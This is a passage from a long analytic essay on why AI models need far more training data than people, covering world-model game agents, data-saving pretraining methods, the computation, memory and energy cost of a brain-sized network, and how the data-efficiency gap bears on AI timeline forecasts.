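Wang and colleagues published an agent of this kind, EfficientZero V2, in 2024. As it plays a video game, it learns to predict the rewards and new situations that each action would lead to. Before each move, it samples a few possible actions, predicts what would follow, and devotes more of its search to the promising ones. It also uses its improved model to review old experience and work out what it should have done.

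The agent was tested on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark scores 1, its average was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. The average is high partly because of a few very large wins, such as about 62,000 points in *Asterix*, where the human score is 8,500. The agent beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11, including *Private Eye*, where it got 100 points and the human score is around 70,000.

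The losses mostly come from games where the player must explore a large area or wait a long time for a reward. People start those games knowing that doors lead somewhere and that clues are worth following. Dubey and colleagues made this sort of knowledge useless by redrawing their game. A world model can't supply it, because the model learns only from what the agent has already encountered. But in fast games with frequent rewards, an artificial network far smaller than a brain can already learn from about as little play as a person.

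In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap introduced Dreamer 4, an agent that learned the building game *Minecraft* without playing it. They trained a simulator on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the players' key presses and mouse movements. The agent then practised entirely inside the simulator, choosing actions and learning from the predicted results. When they tested it in the real game, it found diamonds, which takes thousands of decisions in the right order. It did much better than earlier agents that imitated human players and used 100 times as much data.

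The simulator predicted the effect of each action nearly as well when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of video included key presses. Learning mostly from video could matter for robots, since there is far more video of people doing things than recordings of their exact movements. But 2,500 hours is more than a year of full-time play, and a new player surely needs much less to find a diamond.

This approach helps language models less in mathematics and programming, where much of their reinforcement learning takes place. A developer can run a program to see whether it works, which is more accurate than having a network predict the result and usually takes less computation. Learned simulators are more useful where real practice is slow or dangerous, as in driving.

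### Whether imagined practice counts

EfficientZero V2 played for two hours, not counting the many moves it simulated. Byrnes would include those moves when comparing AI with people, just as he counts all 40 million games AlphaZero played against itself, no matter how few of them it needed to play for real.

The usual reply is that people also replay and imagine things. The hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, replays recent experience during rest and sleep. If nobody counts a person's replayed and imagined experience as data, it seems unfair to count an agent's.

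The arithmetic supports Byrnes, at least for AlphaZero. To imagine 40 million chess games in 20 years, a person would have to finish one every ten seconds while awake, or every 16 seconds if they continued through the night. One commenter suggested to Byrnes that most human simulation might be unconscious and run orders of magnitude faster than real events, but Byrnes didn't find that plausible.

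A better reply is that people may need fewer imagined steps because each step covers more. A person planning a trip imagines driving to the airport as one step, without simulating each turn of the wheel, while most artificial world models predict one small action at a time. If so, people get much more from each imagined step, which supports Byrnes's broader view that the brain has a better method and gives developers something specific to copy.

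Byrnes objects only to what such results are taken to show about human learning, not to their usefulness to developers. By the same reasoning, he would exclude savings from repeating text, and presumably from synthetic text. Yang and colleagues' model processed 200 billion tokens with or without their method, so the method saved nothing if every token counts. The cellular automata meet this stricter standard because they reduced the total number of tokens the model had to process.

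### Computation and size

Most of these methods save data by using more computation. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining needs a fully trained model before it can begin, so it roughly doubles the computation used for training, even before counting what it takes to find similar documents and write new ones. EfficientZero V2 simulates several possible futures for every move it makes. The sequence-of-thoughts model can't process a whole passage in parallel, because it has to finish one sentence before starting the next.

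The cellular automata are an exception because they save both data and computation. Their 164 million tokens are less than 0.2 per cent of the text used for the largest model, and the training that follows needs fewer tokens. GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words also used roughly 40 times less computation than GPT-2 trained on 100 million. Methods that save both are hard to find, and developers would adopt them even if text were unlimited.

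| Method for text | Saving in data | Computation | Largest model tested | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | more than 10 times, against a weak baseline | about 40 times less | 120 million | not clear |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | about 2 to 2.5 times | at least double | 6 billion | larger share of the oracle's gain |
| Cellular automata first | 1.3 to 1.6 times | less, by a similar factor | 3 billion | mixed |
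| Sequence of thoughts | 1.05 to 1.08 times | slower training | 85 million | about the same gain |

If a method helps larger models more, its gain would multiply with the gain from size. There is some sign of this with synthetic text, where the larger model recovered more of the oracle's advantage on questions and did best with 250 billion synthetic tokens, twice the number that worked best for the smaller model. The results for cellular automata conflict. On educational web pages, the improvement in perplexity rose from 4 per cent at 1.6 billion parameters to 6 per cent at 3 billion, although the larger model also had more text. On another web corpus, the improvement fell from 8.6 per cent at 400 million parameters to 5.8 per cent at 3 billion.

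It also matters whether a method divides the data requirement by a fixed number or makes loss fall faster as data grow. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, reducing the data term tenfold takes about 540 times as much text, because the exponent is 0.366. If a better method raised the exponent to 0.5, the same reduction would take only 100 times as much, and the advantage would keep growing with scale. The sequence-of-thoughts model has almost the same exponent as GPT-2, 0.152 against 0.149, so its saving is close to a fixed factor. Yang and colleagues leave open which kind of saving synthetic text provides. Their method doesn't work on a small scale, where the model's writing may be incoherent, so measuring the exponent would be expensive.

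### How far the methods would go together

Kim and colleagues estimated that regularisation and ensembling cut the data needed by a factor of 5.17, which already assumes models of unlimited size. Multiplying that by the savings from synthetic text, cellular automata and sequences of thoughts gives a total saving of between 14 and 22 times. A 22-fold saving would reduce DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens to 1.5 trillion, still about 7,500 times Patel's figure for a childhood. It would reduce the 88 billion tokens of elementary-school text in *LittleLearner* to 4 billion, about 30 times what a 12-year-old has heard.

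Using Slowrun's 12.9 instead would bring the total to about 55, slightly above the lowest of the fairer estimates of the human advantage. But part of that 12.9 comes from ordinary good practice that Slowrun's weak baseline lacked and the other experiments already had.

Even 14 may be too high, because the methods' savings could overlap. Ensembles and synthetic documents both help a model find patterns that it would miss in ordinary training, and a model that has learned those patterns from one can't gain them again from the other. The product excludes GPT-BERT's factor of ten because its blank-filling probably overlaps with regularisation. Sentence markers are a small, measured example of overlap. They improve GPT-2 by themselves, but the sequence-of-thoughts model already uses them, so adding the two gains would count the markers twice.

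The experiments also measured different things. Lee and colleagues had plenty of text and used each token once, while Yang and colleagues compared their method with repeating the text 20 times and judged it mainly by answers to questions. Neither group worked at a scale near 200 million tokens, so synthetic text might be useless at that scale, and cellular automata might be much more valuable than the factor of 1.6 suggests.

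Combined methods can also save more data than the product of their separate savings. In the Stanford experiments, enlarging the model achieved little until stronger weight decay made the extra parameters useful. Training models of different sizes on the same small body of text, with all of these methods in place, would show whether something similar happens here.

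## What a brain-sized network would cost in computation, memory and energy

None of the pretraining experiments on fixed text used a network with more than 9 billion parameters. A brain-sized network would have about 100 trillion, counting one for each synapse. The computation and energy needed to train it depend mostly on how much text it processes.

### Two training runs

At six operations per parameter for each token, training a dense network of that size for one pass over Patel's 200 million tokens would take

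6 × 10^14 × (2 × 10^8) = 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

OpenAI used more than twice as many operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and a recent frontier run used about 800 times as many, based on the estimate of around 10^26 in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, gives a basis for converting operations into money. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and cost $490 million. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that draws on Epoch's data, lists the run at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Each chip therefore averaged about 5.7 × 10^14 operations a second. At the same speed and price, one pass with the brain-sized network would take 59,000 chip-hours and cost about $120,000. Sixteen passes would cost about $2 million, and 960 passes, as many as in Slowrun's June result, about $110 million.

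These figures are rough, because xAI's public statements about Grok 4 were vague and a network this large would probably use its chips less efficiently. Even so, a frontier laboratory could afford the most direct test of the size argument, probably including the long training run on 100 million words that Gwern proposes.

Compute-optimal training, at 20 tokens per parameter, would take 2 × 10^15 tokens, 60 times as many as DeepSeek-V4 used, and 1.2 × 10^30 operations, 2,400 times as many as Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the world's largest AI data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI had projected would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July. The whole site would need about 60 years for this training run. If it could keep every chip busy, it could do the arithmetic for the single pass in about three minutes.

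### Why memory is the harder limit

A computer that trains a network has to store more than the parameters. In a common setup, the working copy of each parameter takes 2 bytes, and its latest gradient, which indicates how to adjust it, takes another 2. Training with Adam, a widely used algorithm, also requires a more precise copy of the parameter, a running average of its gradients and a running average of their squares, at 4 bytes each. The total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 petabytes (1.6 million gigabytes) for the brain-sized network. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 20,000 of them just to hold this data.

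Memory limits a run on little text more than computation does. A thousand H100s could do the arithmetic for the single pass in two and a half days, but they have only a twentieth of the memory it needs.

Engineers have found ways around the limit. *ZeRO* (2019) showed how to fit a trillion parameters on 1,024 chips by dividing the data stored for each parameter during training among the chips, instead of keeping a full copy on every one. Computation was then the bigger obstacle, because no AI cluster could train such a model in a reasonable time. *ZeRO-Infinity* (Rajbhandari, Ruwase and colleagues, 2021) put the minimum for a trillion parameters at 800 of Nvidia's older V100 chips, which implies 80,000 for a brain-sized network. Its system also used ordinary processor memory and solid-state drives, which made room for tens or even hundreds of trillions of parameters on the clusters of the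 day.

Slower memory can leave the chips idle, though, especially with small batches, because the computer has to update all 100 trillion parameters after each batch, however little text it contains. Min found that small batches make extra parameters more useful when text is scarce, so the settings that save the most data would also strain memory the most.

A mixture of experts reduces the computation but not the memory. DeepSeek-V4 uses about 3 per cent of its parameters for each token. A brain-sized network with the same proportion would have 3 trillion active parameters, so a single pass over the childhood text would take only 3.7 × 10^21 operations. Training on 2 × 10^15 tokens would take 3.7 × 10^28 operations, still more than 70 times as many as training Grok 4 took. The computer would still need 1.6 petabytes of memory, because it would have to store every expert.

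A mixture of experts would also probably reduce the need for data less than a dense network would, because each expert would learn from only about 6 million of the 200 million tokens in a pass.

### What the brain uses

A brain that runs on 20 watts for 18 years uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours. Its computation is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows which processes in neurons matter for thinking.

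Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared four ways to estimate the answer. The one he relied on most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. The second scales up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina. The third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit, and the fourth starts from how much information moves around the brain.

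Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and put the chance of needing more than 10^21 at less than 10 per cent. One way to reach 10^15 is to assume that 10^14 synapses each pass on one signal a second and that imitating each signal takes ten operations.

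Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, so the central estimate gives 5.7 × 10^23 operations by adulthood, with a plausible range from 5.7 × 10^21 to 5.7 × 10^25. This assumes that learning adds little to the computation needed to perform tasks, which may be wrong. Grok 4's training used nearly 900 times the central total and about nine times the top of the range. If Carlsmith is roughly right, AI developers already use more computation than a brain does by adulthood, so a lack of computation can't explain why their models need more data.

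The brain's advantage is in memory. Two H100s could supply 10^15 operations a second, but it would take 1,250 of them to store 100 trillion parameters at one byte each. Carlsmith mentions that when Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of energy. It multiplied the chip-hours by the H100's maximum power of 700 watts, roughly doubled the result to include switches and other equipment, and added a fifth for cooling and power conversion. It then took off a quarter because training rarely draws full power. The total would run about 98,000 brains from birth to 18. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, says that training a language model uses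 a million times as much energy as a brain, even allowing for the difference in training time. That ratio is about ten times too high for Grok 4, and a training run of 3 gigawatt-hours would use only about 1,000 times as much energy as a brain does by adulthood.

The table uses Grok 4's energy per operation to estimate the energy for the other training runs. One megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

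| | Operations | Energy in megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain to age 18, Carlsmith's central estimate | 5.7 × 10^23 | 3.2 |
| Brain-sized mixture of experts, one pass over 200 million tokens | 3.7 × 10^21 | 2.3 |
| Brain-sized dense network, one pass | 1.2 × 10^23 | 74 |
| Brain-sized dense network, 960 passes | 1.2 × 10^26 | 71,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 310,000 |
| Brain-sized dense network, compute-optimal | 1.2 × 10^30 | 740 million |

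The compute-optimal run would use as much electricity as all of US industry does in about eight months. Spread over a year, it would draw 85 gigawatts. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

Grok 4's training used about 2.2 trillionths of a joule per operation. By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain uses about 110 times less. If 10^13 operations a second are enough to match the brain, it is no more efficient than the data centre, but if 10^17 are needed, it is 11,000 times more efficient. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that AI hardware becomes about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, hardware would take about 14 years to become 110 times more efficient.

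### Saving data can cost energy

Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a network with 100 trillion parameters could match the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla after training on 6.6 times less text. It would be about 1,400 times larger, so training it would still take over 200 times as much computation. After training, it would need about 1,400 times as much computation per token.

Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a lower figure of 0.34 watt-hours per ChatGPT prompt, which the programmer Simon Willison compares with about five to ten seconds of Netflix. A brain uses these amounts of energy in one to two minutes, and a person would probably take longer to write a similar answer. Current models therefore compare well with people on energy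 for short answers, although they use much more when they work on long tasks as agents.

A brain-sized dense network would lose that advantage. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so each token would need 200 trillion operations. Ostrovsky estimates that a chatbot's entire response takes roughly 100 trillion. At Grok 4's energy per operation, a 300-token answer would use about 37 watt-hours, or 60 times as much as a free chatbot's answer today. At five tokens a second, slightly faster than speech, the network would perform 10^15 operations a second, which is also Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. It would draw about 2,200 watts, compared with the brain's 20.

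Distillation can recover much of this. In the Stanford experiments, it preserved most of an ensemble's advantage. A developer could train the huge network on scarce data, then use it to generate text for training a small model that answers users.

The teacher would still have to write the student's training text. Writing a trillion tokens would take 2 × 10^26 operations and about 124 gigawatt-hours, far more than training the student on them once. If the student's answers used about as much energy as current chatbots', each would save around 36 watt-hours, and the developer would recover the energy after 3.4 billion answers. ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026, so a service of that size would reach that total with fewer than four answers per user. The bigger uncertainty is how much ability the student would lose. Huang and colleagues found that small models have little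 room for rare material, so a student might fail to retain some of what the teacher learned.

### What the energy comparison leaves out

Each person has to learn separately, while a developer can train a model once and copy it. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this lets developers afford very inefficient training, because they spread its cost over billions of sessions. If Grok 4 gave a trillion answers, its training energy would come to 0.3 watt-hours per answer.

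The final training run accounts for less than a quarter of the computation used for research and development at each of the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures. The rest goes to experiments, failed attempts and unreleased models.

The 20-watt figure for humans covers the brain but not the rest of the body, or homes, schools and transport. Epoch AI's figures imply that the average American accounts for about 81,000 kilowatt-hours a year in total. By that measure, training Grok 4 took as much energy as raising about 210 Americans to the age of 18, rather than the 98,000 implied by brain energy alone. The comparison isn't exact, because the American figure includes fuel as well as electricity. A full count for AI would also include the energy used to make the chips and perhaps some of the energy used by the people who wrote the training text.

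### Hardware with fixed parameters

Current chips use a lot of energy moving parameters from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. In the hardware that Wright and colleagues propose, the parameters would be built in and would never have to move. The HC1 chip, made by the company Taalas, is already a version of this, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wired into it. The chip reportedly runs about ten times faster than ordinary AI chips and uses about a tenth of the power. It still has to move the intermediate results of each calculation, which limits the energy saving.

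Wright and colleagues also consider storing a trained network's parameters in a block of glass, as tiny variations in how the glass bends light. Pulses of light would perform the calculation as they passed through. Most of the energy would go into creating the pulses and reading the result, so a network with 1,000 times as many parameters would need only about ten times as much energy. By their estimates, each step of a brain-sized network would take about 0.0005 joules, compared with 100 joules on today's chips. If such a device worked, developers could use very large networks to learn from less data without using so much energy on every answer.

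Nobody has built such a device, and Wright and colleagues call their numbers physics calculations rather than engineering designs. Fixed hardware would also do little for training, because finding the parameters would still require programmable computers. The finished device could keep learning, as a brain does, only through any adjustable parts its makers added.

Hardware that learns for itself might avoid those problems, but each device would have to learn separately. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has suggested that running a trillion parameters on a few watts may require what he calls mortal computation. Each device would learn parameters suited to its own physical quirks, much as a brain does, and they wouldn't work in any other device. Developers could then no longer train one network and copy it for a billion users, so a network that needed trillions of tokens would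 be far less practical on such hardware than one that could learn from a few hundred million.

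## What the gap means for forecasts of AI

Some forecasters take the gap in sample efficiency as a sign that human-level AI could arrive suddenly and train on a home computer. Others take it as a sign that human-level AI is decades away. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites Byrnes as an example of the first view and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, as an example of the second. Byrnes replied in the comments that the two positions sounded compatible to him, and he is largely right, since he and Bouchard both think that current methods lack something fundamental. They disagree about how soon someone will find it and how fast AI would then improve, and the size of the gap does little to settle either question.

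### Training on one graphics card

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) guesses that human-level AI will need only about one consumer gaming card, even to train from scratch. He expects training to take a thousand times less computation than language models used in 2022. He thinks that once a system of the new kind does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research. Tens of thousands of groups could then train one, so governments would gain little by watching the large data centres. He thinks this is probably 5 to 25 years away.

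The gap is only a small part of his case, which rests mainly on his estimate of how much computation the brain does. He also argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold at most about 100 billion bits (12.5 gigabytes) of learned information once all redundancy is removed. That would fit in the memory of a gaming graphics card.

If that figure is right, a trained mind might run on small hardware, but training it might still take much larger hardware. According to the size argument, the brain's spare connections let it learn from little data. Kim and colleagues had to train their whole ensemble before they could compress it into one small model.

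The limit on computation is also tight. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, and a thousandth of that is 5.9 × 10^20. A learner running at 10^13 operations a second, the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain, would use that up in less than two years. For Byrnes to be right, either the brain must compute less than Carlsmith thought plausible or a machine must learn faster than a child.

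In the LessWrong post, training human-level AI is estimated to take at least a thousand times as much computation as the best consumer graphics card can provide, because most known ways of saving data require extra computation. Its author concludes that controls on computing hardware would still matter, at least for training. Some of that thousandfold factor may come only from wanting to train quickly, since fitting 18 years of learning into a week takes about 940 times as much hardware as learning in real time. Known methods are also weak evidence about undiscovered ones. Training first on cellular automata saved both data and computation, and by Carlsmith's central estimate a brain learns with less computation than frontier developers already use. The algorithm Byrnes expects could exist, but the gap isn't good evidence for it, because size and priors might explain much of the gap.

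### Decades of unsolved problems

In *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) put the chance of human-level AI by the end of 2032 below 0.1 per cent, and later put the chance by the end of 2034 below 0.02 per cent. The main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, which learned to imitate human games and then played itself for 60,000 years of game time, by Bouchard's figure. A professional who had played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have had 23 years of practice, so Bouchard concludes that people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. The estimate in the LessWrong post, calculated from AlphaStar's published settings, is 13,300 years of self-play, which lowers the ratio to nearly 600.

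Bouchard argues that developers can't overcome such a gap by scaling. Many skills, such as psychotherapy, leave almost no public record to train on, and most jobs keep changing, so a worker has to adapt from a few examples. Bouchard also cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that if developers expanded reinforcement learning by as much again as they already have, it would take five times the world's annual electricity, assuming training becomes no more efficient.

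*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists data efficiency among six problems on which, in Bouchard's view, language models have made no progress. It calls human-level AI very unlikely within five to ten years and says nobody can tell whether it is 30 or 120 years away. That uncertainty is easier to defend than a chance below 0.1 per cent, because a problem nobody knows how to solve could take decades or be solved next year. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers became central to training every frontier model within one year, 2025.

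Some of Bouchard's claims have already failed. In November 2025, Bouchard asked why language models had not produced one correct and novel idea in any academic field, and argued that an AI system that can't adapt from a small amount of data can't do research as people do. A year later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and library used to check the proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

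The proof is also awkward for Byrnes. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis, then unsolved, to show that a valuable discovery can elude people for a long time. He also predicted that language models would help find the next kind of AI only in the way that search engines and programming libraries do, but Claude's contribution to the proof went well beyond that kind of help.

However, mathematics is unusually well suited to a learner that needs a lot of data. The proof can't have been in the training data, but a model can practise proving other things, and a computer can check every step. Failed attempts use computation but very little data. Few other kinds of research can be checked so easily and reliably.

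### When inefficient training pays

Patel accepts that training is very inefficient but argues that it can still be profitable. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he imagines a person who has to read every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would train that person, because they would be old before they started work and could then handle only one project at a time. A model can be trained on all that code and then use what it learned in billions of sessions.

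A simple formula shows when this works. Suppose that teaching a model a skill costs F, a person charges w for each task and running the model costs r per task. Automation pays for itself after

F / (w − r)

tasks. With made-up figures of $20 million, $100 and $1, that is about 202,000 tasks. Bookkeepers do that many all the time, but a rare specialism might never need so many.

Better sample efficiency would lower F and make more kinds of work worth automating. Making models larger is a poor way to achieve this alone, because it also raises r. Suppose a much larger network needed a seventh of the data but cost 60 times as much to run, roughly the energy penalty for a brain-sized dense network. F would fall to about $2.9 million and r would rise to $60, so the threshold would be about 71,000 tasks, compared with 29,000 if r had stayed at $1.

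The LessWrong post agrees with Patel that even a permanent hundredfold gap in data efficiency wouldn't prevent rapid automation. People would keep an advantage only where automating the work costs more than their wages and the work changes faster than developers can train models to do it.

Recent results on paid work support this. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. Anthropic can spread the cost of that improvement over all its customers, however much data it took.

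Patel thinks this approach fails in jobs that regularly involve problems far from the training data. He includes software engineering, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026, largely because AI makes them more useful. The Remote Labor Index is a weak test of this claim because a freelance project has a brief and ends on delivery, so the agent doesn't have to spend months learning how one employer works. Even on these projects, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional almost 59 per cent of the time.

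In the earlier essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) based a forecast on what developers were doing. He argued that training particular skills into models through reinforcement learning would be pointless if developers were close to building a model that learns like a person. But training a skill that earns back its cost within a year is worthwhile even if a better learner arrives the year after, so the spending reveals little about what developers expect.

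### Whether automated researchers could close the gap

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He left for a later essay the question of whether AI could do that without human sample efficiency. Forecasts differ largely because people answer this question differently. In an exchange recorded in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds by the end of 2028 because he expected automated programmers to speed up the research.

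Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues in detail that companies will scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. AI would then rapidly improve its own software inside data centres and develop, among other things, a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. It would use that algorithm to learn other jobs. If a thousand people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

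This depends on two assumptions. The first is that software progress doesn't require a growing supply of data. Such progress means getting the same ability from less computation and data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. The second is that learning algorithms transfer between domains much better than trained networks do. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm learned both games. Similarly, people do string theory with brains that evolved for life on the savanna.

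Forethought accepts that data would slow the process. Developers now get much of their best data from human experts and software that people wrote, but AI that surpasses people would have to create better data itself. Newly invented techniques would also lack the millions of tutorials and code examples from which models learned about transformers, a burden Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". It argues that each burden would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate.

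Suppose that successive steps would have taken 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, for a total of two years. If each step takes 1.5 times as long, the total is three years, but the steps still get shorter. If that multiplier instead doubled with each step, from 1.5 to 3 to 6, every step would take 18 months and progress would never accelerate. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant multiplier but has no measurements of it. It would be surprised if the explosion took more than twice as long as it otherwise would.

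Forethought also concedes that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research, because few records show things like good research judgement. It grants that much of the measured progress in software may come from better data, and that it's unclear how much the sample efficiency of language model training has improved. It also acknowledges that some advances work better with more computation, which could prevent the acceleration altogether. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence, since earlier studies used flawed data and models.

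In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI isolated in a data centre couldn't become superintelligent at most things. For most jobs, Reed says, the available text describes the work without recording the steps, so training on it is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Better sample efficiency can't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

Reed doubts that simulations could replace information from real-world deployment, because the automated researchers would have no reliable way to check them. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a common test. Some information, such as what customers want, may not exist until someone offers them a product. Reed therefore expects progress outside programming to depend on slow, expensive deployment throughout the economy.

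The argument about missing data is weaker if the learner is as efficient as a person, because a new employee also starts without a record of the job and gets the data by doing it. Reed's better argument is that a laboratory can't tell which learning algorithm is best without a varied set of real problems. EMPA, for example, learned simple games about as efficiently as people, but largely because its creators gave it assumptions that matched those games. A laboratory that relied on scores from digital tasks might choose a similar algorithm and mistake it for a general learner.

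Forethought proposes testing each algorithm on very different digital tasks and a few real ones, which should expose the worst cases. Success would depend partly on why people learn efficiently, because a better learning rule would probably transfer to new jobs, but well-chosen priors might not.

One advantage for automated researchers would be that some kinds of sample efficiency are easy to measure. Slowrun, for example, ranks its entries by loss alone. AI could try thousands of ideas in small training runs, although a method that lowers loss might still not learn as a person does. If Gwern is right that the necessary method requires a network near the size of the brain, each long trial might cost around $110 million. Computation would then limit the research much more than a shortage of ideas would.

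### How Cotra's forecast uses the brain

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published an influential forecast that used the brain to estimate how much computation advanced AI would need. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* summarises the method. The main versions assume a network with about the processing power of the brain and use scaling laws to estimate how much data a network of that size needs. They also set a horizon, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. That might be a second when predicting a word but years when running a company. In simplified form,

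computation = operations per second × seconds per data point × number of data points.

At 20 data points per parameter, a network with 10^14 parameters needs 2 × 10^15 data points. If the network performs 10^15 operations a second and each data point covers one second, training takes 2 × 10^30 operations. If each data point covers an hour, training takes 7 × 10^33 operations. Cotra's own central estimates were roughly 10^32, 10^34 and 10^37 operations for short, medium and long horizons.

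In this calculation a larger network needs more data, but according to the size argument it needs less. The two are compatible because the size argument is about the data needed to match a smaller network, while Cotra's main versions in effect assume that human-level AI requires training a brain-sized network until it performs close to its best.

Cotra gave less weight to another version, the lifetime anchor, which starts from the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. By Carlsmith's central estimate, that is about 10^24 operations. Training Grok 4 took 500 times as many, and it still learns less efficiently than a person, so that much computation isn't enough with current methods.

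Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains why Cotra's median now looks too late. Cotra expected effective computation, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as hardware and spending, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra put it at 30 per cent a year, mainly from a study of image recognition, while later data gave 200 per cent. Putting the newer growth rates into an updated version of the model moved its estimate from 2043 to 2030. If much of that 200 per cent came from better data, as Forethought thinks possible, the new date also depends on developers continuing to improve their data.

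Cotra also estimated that the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by a factor of about 300, give or take a factor of ten. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on an objection from the commenter David Schneider-Joseph that the estimate relied on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, and he considers them very little help in estimating how efficiently a machine learns.

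Whether size alone can close the gap could change such a forecast a great deal. Compute-optimal training of a brain-sized dense network would take 1.2 × 10^30 operations. If the same network could learn as much from a childhood's worth of text as a person does, it would need only between 1.2 × 10^23 operations for one pass through the text and 1.2 × 10^26 for 960 passes. With effective computation growing 10.7-fold a year, that would bring the forecast date forward by four to seven years. Developers already have enough computation for this training, so the main obstacle would be memory.

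If the fitted scaling laws are right, larger models would hardly change the forecast date. Making a compute-optimal model unlimited in size would reduce the data it needs by a factor of about 2 to 14, but the larger network would use more computation than it saved. The extra size would help only if developers ran out of data. Cotra's calculation leaves out that possibility, because it includes the computation needed to process the text but not the difficulty of finding it.

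A new method could make the calculation irrelevant. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes argues that once researchers understood how the brain learns, training from scratch could plausibly cost less than $10 million, with mature systems in wide use within ten years. Cotra had rejected the assumptions behind that scenario. Growth in computing power is a poor guide to when researchers will discover a new method, though it can help forecasters estimate when a known one will become affordable.
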